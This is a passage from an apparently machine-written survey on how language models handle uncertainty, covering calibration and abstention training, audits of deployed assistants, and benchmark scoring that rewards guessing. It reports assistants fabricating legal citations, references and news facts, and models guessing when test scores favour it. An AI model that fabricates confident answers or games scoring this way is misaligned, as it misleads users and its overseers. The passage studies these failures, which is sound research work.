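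A model's percentages can be wrong while the order in which they rank its answers is still informative, so a higher calibration error after post-training doesn't mean that the scores have become useless. Terven and colleagues took P(True) scores from Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They adjusted the scores with a scale and a shift fitted to 500 marked answers, which improved the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 and left AUROC at 0.779. Part of the overconfidence of post-trained models may therefore be easy to correct, at least for a developer who has marked answers to similar questions.

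### Confidence in the course of reasoning

A reasoning model's confidence can change as it writes. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems in three ways. The first copy imitated correct solutions by a larger model. The second received ordinary reasoning training. The third learned by distillation: it wrote its own solutions, and the larger model supplied a target for each token.

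The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured one next token over the alternatives. They tested whether the model's confidence before it began to reason predicted which problems it would solve. They then sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote, first among all of them and then among only the most confident tenth.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all | Accuracy, vote among most confident tenth |
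|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reasoning training | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After ordinary reasoning training, confidence in finished solutions was useful, but initial confidence was misleading, with an AUROC of 0.32. Li and colleagues interpret this as a weak ability to judge difficulty. However, initial confidence may contain a real signal that runs in the wrong direction, because an AUROC of 0.5 would mean no information, and reversing these scores would give 0.68, higher than any of the other copies.

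The distilled copy showed the opposite pattern. Its confidence was informative early in a solution, but towards the end the copy became more confident when wrong than when right.

Li and colleagues then used confidence from only the informative part of each solution, which raised the accuracy of the copy with reasoning training to 63.5%, 6.1 points above the ordinary vote. They chose those parts using results on the 2024 AIME contest, one of their four test sets, so the gain may be slightly inflated. The AIME contests are also small, so an 11-point gain on the 2025 problems from voting among the most confident tenth of solutions is three or four problems out of 30. The study covers only maths and one small model. Its confidence scores aren't percentages, so it measures how well confidence ranks solutions rather than calibration in the strict sense.

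### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how often four small models abstained on unanswerable questions before and after reasoning training. The training set was about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers.

All four models abstained less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable maths word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%, a much larger drop than the 1 or 2 points that Kirichenko and colleagues found for the last training stage of Tülu 3. However, the four models rarely abstained even before training, and a reply counted as an abstention only if its final answer was "I don't know", so the test missed replies that explained the problem in other words.

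To reverse the effect, Shi and colleagues had o3-mini rewrite some of the training problems so that their answers could not be determined. In one of them, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem states that the numbers start with 1, so they must run to 69, and the erased number is 7. Without that information, they could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model with ordinary reasoning training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

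The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unsolvable one, and 0 for everything else. The table compares ordinary reasoning training with training in which 10% of the problems were unsolvable.

| Model | Abstained, maths | Abstained, factual | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
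| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

This is good evidence that the choice of training problems causes much of the failure to abstain. The training lowered accuracy modestly on easy problems and more on the contest, and the loss grew with the share of unsolvable problems. When half the training problems were unsolvable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. Faulty data may explain some of the loss. A manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's rewrites were not properly unanswerable, and training on those would reward a model for giving up on a solvable problem.

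The results on factual questions are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but all five sets of answerable questions were mathematical. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model that abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions would also decline many answerable ones.

### A reward for abstaining

*TruthRL*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), uses questions that have answers and changes the reward instead. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. A model that maximizes this reward would answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

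The training method compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group has two replies, one that abstains and one that is wrong. If everything except a correct answer scores −1, the two replies tie and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, abstaining scores higher than the wrong answer, so the method reinforces it.

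The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The model abstained on the remaining questions. Training used only one of the four sets, CRAG.

| Training | From memory: right | From memory: wrong | With documents: right | With documents: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
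| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Training with TruthRL instead of the two-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half but lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, and by about 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B. On a group of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the trained Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the training reduced the share of wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7% and raised accuracy slightly.

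The training transferred less well to MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Answering from memory, the Llama model got 8% right and 16% wrong. Two-thirds of its answers were wrong, although the training reward favoured abstaining whenever an answer was more likely wrong than right. Both models scored below zero on MuSiQue, with and without documents, so a program that always abstained would have done better. After training, both models abstained far more often, but not always where their accuracy was low.

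Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions a reward of 0.5 or −0.5. The positive reward led to more abstentions, and the negative reward led to more wrong answers. Both gave a lower overall score than a reward of zero did.

### A reward for an accurate percentage

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

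reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q = p. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. With q = p, the expected reward simplifies to p², which increases with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

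Some other penalties that reward honest probabilities would fail here. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be false and stating 0% confidence.

In the HotpotQA experiment, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, with accuracy of 62.1% against 63.0% for ordinary reasoning training. Two thirds of the questions lacked at least one of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the model had to account for missing information. With training on maths instead, RLCR cut the calibration error on maths from 0.26 to 0.10, at almost the same accuracy.

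Calibration transferred only partly. Training on HotpotQA cut the calibration error on the six other datasets from 0.40 to 0.21 without reducing accuracy, but the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. When asked the same question repeatedly, the trained model sometimes gave contradictory answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%.

The improvement came mainly from the reward. Prompting the ordinary reasoning model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis.

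RLCR doesn't make a model abstain. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough to give an answer, and that depends on how serious an error would be.

### Training the model or training a filter

Terven and colleagues use the reward to teach a model when to answer and when to abstain. Each question comes with a required confidence τ. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ, and an abstention 0. At τ = 0.85, these rewards are 0.15, −0.85 and 0. An answer with probability p of being correct has an average reward of p − τ, so the model should answer only if p is greater than τ.

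The study compared two ways of achieving this with Qwen3-14B. The first was reinforcement learning with this reward, in twelve runs across four variants of the method. The second left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy as a filter, using 8,000 of the answering model's answers marked right or wrong. The filter estimated the probability that an answer was correct and released the answer only if the estimate exceeded τ. The tests set τ to 0.65 and 0.85 and used new questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a question set based on web searches.

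| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: average score | NQ-Open: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Rescaled P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the trained filter answered more questions than rescaled P(True) and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, none of the methods in the study beat a program that always abstained. The NQ-Open scores are low partly because the automatic grading accepted only exact matches. A partial review by hand found many valid answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting those grades raised the filter's score to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the filter is better than always abstaining.

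The comparisons between reinforcement-learning variants were inconclusive, and their results changed direction between runs. One difficulty is that the penalty can cancel out. At a threshold of τ = 0.65, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At τ = 0.85, they earn 0.15 and −0.85, so the difference is 1 in both cases. If every reply in a group is an answer rather than an abstention, subtracting the group's average reward removes the effect of τ. The model therefore learns what the threshold means only from groups that include an abstention.

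These results don't contradict *TruthRL*, which used a fixed penalty, different data and a more flexible grader. These runs were also small, with 504 training questions each. Still, the results suggest that a developer with a limited budget may do better to train a filter, although each answer then needs an extra scoring step.

### A guarantee, and the assumption behind it

Conformal abstention sets a threshold in a way that comes with a statistical guarantee, without retraining the model. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a version in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*:

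1. Ask the model n questions with known answers. Record an uncertainty score for each reply, such as its perplexity, and whether the reply was correct.
2. Choose the share of questions the model should answer and find the score that separates this share from the rest.
3. For a new question, release the answer if its score is at or below that threshold, and otherwise abstain.

Suppose a model gets 500 of 999 test questions right and should answer 40% of new questions. The threshold is then the 400th lowest of the 999 scores. The first guarantee is that the probability of the model answering a new question is between 40% and 40.1%.

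The second guarantee is a lower bound on the accuracy of released answers. Suppose 350 of the 500 correct replies are at or below the threshold. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a released answer is correct equals the probability that a correct answer is released, times the overall accuracy, divided by the probability that any answer is released. After small corrections for sample size, this is at least (350/501) × (500/999) / 0.401, or 87%.

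Earlier work limited the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. This is less useful than limiting the share of its answers that are wrong. If a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 of them wrong, that probability is only 5%, even though half its answers are wrong.

The abstention method can't improve a poor uncertainty score. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, only about 40% of the correct replies would pass the threshold, and the guaranteed accuracy would be about 50%, the same as without abstention. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust the scores by measuring how much the model's stored knowledge changes its internal activations. With this adjustment, released answers were correct 75% of the time on average across six datasets.

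The accuracy guarantee is also a little weaker than it looks, because the derivation treats 500/999 as the model's true accuracy, when it is an estimate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning the test questions and the new question were equally likely to come in any order. This holds if they are all drawn at random from the same source. It fails if the developer sets the threshold with popular trivia and users then ask about obscure towns. The guarantees are also averages over many questions, so even when the assumption holds, they don't apply to each topic separately.

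### Common questions and rare ones

Good calibration on a mixed test can hide poor calibration on rare facts. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, 900 about common facts and 100 about rare ones. It gets 837 of the common ones right (93%) and 63 of the rare ones (63%). Overall, 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the calibration error is zero, but someone who asks only about rare facts will get wrong answers more than a third of the time.

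Terven and colleagues found a similar failure between datasets. They calibrated their filter on TriviaQA and used it unchanged on NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, at most 35% of released answers should be wrong, but 16% were wrong on TriviaQA and 46% on NQ-Open. At 0.85, the limit is 15%, but 11% were wrong on TriviaQA and 34% on NQ-Open. The strict grading inflates all four error rates, but the two datasets clearly need different corrections.

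Training for calibration reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model on maths problems to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The training improved calibration on TriviaQA and a set of graduate-level science questions, though noticeable errors remained.

A developer can test for the problem by measuring calibration separately for rare subjects, for instance by grouping questions by page views, as Mallen and colleagues did for accuracy. This requires many marked answers about rare subjects, because even with 100 answers and an accuracy of 63%, the margin of error is about 9 points.

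### No signal, or a signal that goes unused

A model may fabricate an answer because it has no internal signal that it doesn't know the answer, or because it has such a signal but answers anyway. A high rate of wrong answers is consistent with either explanation.

Several results suggest that models often have signals of uncertainty that their answers don't reflect. The Qwen model whose stated confidence was near certainty on almost everything had token probabilities with an AUROC of 0.72. The models that Liu and colleagues interrupted often output "I don't know" before going on to invent an answer. Wei and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over more sampled replies made Llama 3.1 8B abstain more and fabricate less before any additional training. In the hallucination-tax study, the two instruction-tuned models learned to abstain in only about 50 training steps, which seems too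 fast for them to have acquired the ability from scratch.

Showing that a signal is missing is much harder, because a low score for one method of reading confidence shows only that the method is poor. On NQ-Open, the P(True) scores of Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of only 0.65, but the trained filter, built from the same model, reached 0.79. The case for a missing signal is stronger when training also fails. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smallest model in the hallucination-tax study, hardly learned to abstain on unanswerable maths problems when 10% of its training problems were unsolvable. It did learn when the share was 30%, so the failure at 10% wasn't a fixed limit of the model.

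The two causes need different remedies. If the signal exists, a developer can change the reward, add an instruction or filter the answers. If it doesn't, the model will be as confident in its false answers as in its true ones, and the developer needs an external check, such as a search that runs however confident the model seems.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on such a signal for facts about named people and places. *Knowledgeless Language Models* replaced most names in the training text with placeholders, so its models learned very few such facts and had to rely on the documents supplied. When answering NQ questions from retrieved pages, one of these models abstained 19% of the time and scored 44.9%, while a model trained on the unaltered text abstained 11% of the time and scored 35.7%. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and without documents they could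 answer almost nothing.

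## Errors observed in deployed assistants

In most of the tests so far, the models had no access to the web, and researchers wrote or altered the questions. People who use an assistant ask whatever they like, and the assistant can search for facts it lacks. To find out how often assistants still make errors, researchers either question the products the public uses or look for false statements in documents people wrote with an assistant's help.

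### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest studies of public products, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

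Significant problems appeared in 45% of the answers, but many of these answers weren't false. The most common problem was sourcing. In 31% of answers, the assistant gave no source or one that didn't support the claim. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other assistants, but all four had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of their answers.

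The prompts may have made sourcing worse by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few users would ask for this, and it could lead the assistant to cite a page that doesn't answer the question. The journalists' employers also want more control over how AI companies use their work, so they have a stake in the results.

Some of the errors resemble those in laboratory tests. More than five weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. Because the reply included that date, a missing fact can't fully explain the error. But the reply doesn't show whether the model failed to infer that he was no longer pope or just repeated something from before his death.

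When a user asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been and suggested that the user was thinking of a film. That would be the right kind of reply to a question with a false premise, but two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), counting the extra questions that individual broadcasters added. Most of the questions had answers, so a low refusal rate isn't a fault in itself. Replies saying that the facts weren't yet known might also have counted as answers, though the journalists complained that assistants seldom gave such replies. AA-Omniscience gives a more favourable picture of abstention, but its prompt encourages models to abstain, and its best results come from models released more than a year after this study.

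The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. On its own questions, 51% of 362 answers had a significant problem in the first test and 37% of 237 did in the second, a drop too large to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The BBC had used paid versions of some products in the first test, so the comparison doesn't isolate improvements in the models.

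### False claims in NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots since July 2024. A typical audit uses ten false claims that are spreading online. For each claim, NewsGuard writes a neutral question, a prompt worded as if the claim were true, and a prompt worded as if by a propagandist who wants help spreading it. An audit of 11 chatbots produces 330 responses.

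The table combines results from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), Talbot and Olson's June *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), and NewsGuard's July *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The debunking rates for both Augusts and all figures in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it | Repeated it, among answers given |
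|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The latest overall rate, in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for January 2026, is just over 28%.

False answers nearly doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, but debunkings also rose, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. The margin of debunkings over false answers changed little, from 33 percentage points to 30.

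NewsGuard blames web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages. This is plausible, since Joren and colleagues found that models abstain less when they have documents to read. But the models and the claims also changed between audits. The rate of false answers went from 28% to 20% to 35% in three consecutive audits, so comparing two single months gives only weak evidence of a trend. The fall in non-responses from 31% to zero is harder to attribute to the choice of claims.

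Results for individual chatbots are less certain still. Euronews (2025) reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Inflection's Pi in 57%, or 3 and 17 answers out of 30. That gap is meaningful, but smaller ones often aren't. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) argues that Claude had become more vulnerable to Russian disinformation. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 5 of 30 responses, compared with 3 of 45 in an audit a year earlier, a difference that could easily be chance.

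NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the propagandist prompts as realistic because propagandists do use chatbots. But a chatbot that writes a false article on request hasn't necessarily misjudged the facts, so a third of each audit measures resistance to misuse rather than confident error. The audits also include no true claims, so a chatbot that denied everything surprising would get a perfect score, even though it would regularly make the mistake Gemini made about the astronauts.

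### Why breaking news is sparse data

Data on breaking news can be sparse in all three senses, even when thousands of pages about a story appear within hours. The model has no training support for the event, which happened after it was trained. The pages that a search finds may lack the fact needed to answer the question, so the model is missing premises. Many articles can also repeat a single report, in which case they amount to very few observations.

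During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users cited a screenshot from a flight-tracking site to claim that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Newspapers including *The Telegraph* repeated the story, although the airline denied it and the tracking data showed no such flight. Talbot and Olson point out that a chatbot can't phone the airline to check. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 chatbots presented it as fact.

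Propagandists can mislead a model that treats each article as independent evidence by repeating a false claim across many articles. According to Marchl and colleagues, a network of pro-Russian websites published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to spread 115 false claims, an average of about 55,000 articles per claim.

More recent results are better. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard gave six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Russia had shelled a monastery, and when asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", all six rejected the premise.

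The test also included ordinary search engines, a baseline that most studies lack. A search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

This test's results can't be compared directly with those of the audits, because it had no propagandist prompts and some of its stories were months old, so fact-checkers had time to publish corrections. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context. That is a fair objection to using the failure rate to estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use, but a weaker defence of the answers themselves. Meta AI, for example, presented an invented magazine report as real and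 mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy assistants that search a database of cases and statutes before answering. In a preregistered study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024) tested three of them with more than 200 questions. One vendor had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but a link to a real case doesn't guarantee that the case supports the claim. Magesh and colleagues therefore counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly stated that a source supported a claim.

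By this definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused or didn't properly support its claims. The figures marked "about", "under" or "over" in this table are partly calculated from the published ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
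|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often overall, but a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI was roughly twice as likely to be wrong as one from Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI's overall rate was low largely because it often failed to give a complete answer.

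Magesh and colleagues explain that search helps less in law than with simple facts because the right answer may depend on several decisions from different courts and years. A passage on the right topic may come from the wrong jurisdiction or from a case that a higher court has since overruled, and there may be no documents that settle a new question. The researchers chose their questions to expose weaknesses, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers received false answers. The products are also now more than two years old.

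### Incident reports from radiotherapy

Clinics that treat cancer with radiation report mistakes and near misses, and experts then look for the causes, often with incomplete information. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (2026), Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues gave four models the descriptions of 19 published incidents and asked for the root causes and suggested improvements. Two medical physicists rated each analysis without knowing which model had written it.

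The physicists marked an analysis as hallucinated if it contained fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate information that the incident description didn't support. Each of the 19 cases had two ratings per model. The hallucination rates were 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (4 of 38 ratings), 29% for Grok 3 (11), 32% for GPT-4o (12) and 61% for o3 (23). The physicists agreed on only 79% of cases, so the smaller differences mean little, but o3's rate was significantly higher than every other model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so reasoning training alone can't explain o3's result.

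Most of the hallucinations were minor. They were typically explanatory details that the report didn't justify, and they usually didn't change the recommended action. A single yes-or-no mark per analysis doesn't distinguish them from dangerous hallucinations.

In one case, one of four models gave no root causes. Experts confirmed that this was correct, because the "incident" was a routine alert during treatment and nothing had gone wrong. The other three models supplied causes anyway. The correct response failed every measure in the study, because the scoring assumed that each report described a failure with causes to find.

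### Invented cases in court

In May 2026 a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 for a brief containing seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a clerk had caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and then filed the result without checking it. A benchmark would record only the model's errors, but the damage also depended on how the lawyer used its output.

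*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was only alleged. The database contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

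This is a count of discovered cases, not an error rate. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI and how many invented citations nobody noticed. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled while the share with invented citations halved, the count would stay the same.

The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin credits better models and tools, but lawyers may also have become more careful, and some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. He thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar list for the UK, disagrees about how serious the problem is. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) writes that he knew of only two or three cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries by October 2026, though these include suspected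 and disputed cases.

Comparisons within such lists have the same weakness. About 64% of Lee's entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers, but he warns that this doesn't show which group makes more errors. ChatGPT's frequent appearance in Charlotin's data also doesn't show that it is less reliable than specialised legal tools, since far more people may use it.

### Invented references in research papers

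Researchers can measure how often scientific papers cite fabricated references, because they can check every reference in a large archive. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports on an audit in *The Lancet* of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. Maxim Topaz and colleagues classed a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in any of four databases. They found 4,046, or about one in 24,000. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026.

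*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports about 147,000 invented references in 2025 alone, based on 111 million references in preprints and biomedical papers. That is 36 times the *Lancet* total for more than three years. The collections differ, but a gap this large suggests the result depends heavily on how researchers decide that a reference doesn't exist. The timing in both audits suggests that language models are the cause, though Topaz and colleagues don't rule out others, such as companies that mass-produce fraudulent papers.

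Tests of the newest models seem to contradict this rise. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a non-peer-reviewed analysis that repeated older experiments with 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models invented almost no references or none.

Both findings can be true, because more people now write with AI and many of them use older models. Biomedical papers also typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so those published in early 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025. An audit of papers can't separate these effects, because it's impossible to tell from a false reference which model produced it, or whether a model did at all.

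## Scoring rules that make abstention worthwhile

Developers compare versions of a model largely by their accuracy on tests. On this measure, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, which favours models that guess.

### Why guessing never loses

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, and a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being correct.

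1. If the model abstains, it scores 0.
2. If it answers, it scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.
3. A probability can't be negative, so answering is at least as good on average. Even when the answer turns out to be wrong, the model gets 0, the same as for abstaining.

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if p is above zero, and Kalai and colleagues prove that some answer always meets this condition. If a question has N possible answers and at least one is right, their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, so the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1/N. For a birthday, this is 1 in 365. On 10,000 questions about birthdays missing from its training data, a model that guesses will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, which earns it about 27 points, while a model that always abstains earns 0.

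Multiple-choice tests reward guessing much more. A model that can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions scores 60 if it abstains on the rest and about 70 if it guesses.

### SimpleQA, and two models that took it

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced it, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. But developers often report only a model's accuracy.

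Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction never to abstain.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

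When given only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting just a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. OpenAI's earlier published figures show the same pattern, with a smaller gap in accuracy (24% for o4-mini against 22% for GPT-5-mini).

The guessing results also show that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the test, but its share of correct answers rose by only 6 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right.

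### Ten popular evaluations

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed the tests behind four well-known leaderboards to find out how common this kind of scoring is. Some tests appear on more than one leaderboard, so the review covered ten different ones.

| Leaderboard | Tests it uses |
|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH (hardest level), MuSR |
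| SWE-bench | SWE-bench |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for expressing uncertainty. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. SWE-bench tests whether models can repair software, and answering that the problem is too hard scores the same as submitting a broken repair.

The exception is WildBench, in which another model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10, but even there abstaining earns little credit. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing false statements.

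Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but good calibration doesn't rule out fabrication.

The review is small and uses hand-picked leaderboards, one of which has since stopped updating. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of what a model can do when every question has an answer, but it becomes a problem when it is the main number people use to choose between models.

It is uncertain how much this contributes to fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise for test scores when they choose data, architectures and training methods. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the effect. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, and recent models from OpenAI and Google abstain far more on AA-Omniscience than their predecessors. So developers don't have to build models that guess, though models that abstain look worse in accuracy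 tables.

### What a penalty does

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The average score for an answer with probability p of being correct is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That value is the threshold t. Here is what it means for an answer that is 60% likely to be correct:

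| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

The choice changes at L = 1.5, where the threshold is exactly 60%.

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, answering with 60% confidence earns 0.6 on average and abstaining earns 0.75. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain.

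Some exams for people have long subtracted points for wrong answers, and in 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues add the *open rubric*, which puts the scores for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the question itself. People guess more in an exam than when a friend asks them for directions, because they know which situation they are in. A model given only the question has to infer its situation.

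### The four-model experiment

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether a developer who looked at the scores would adopt a simple method for reducing fabrication. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
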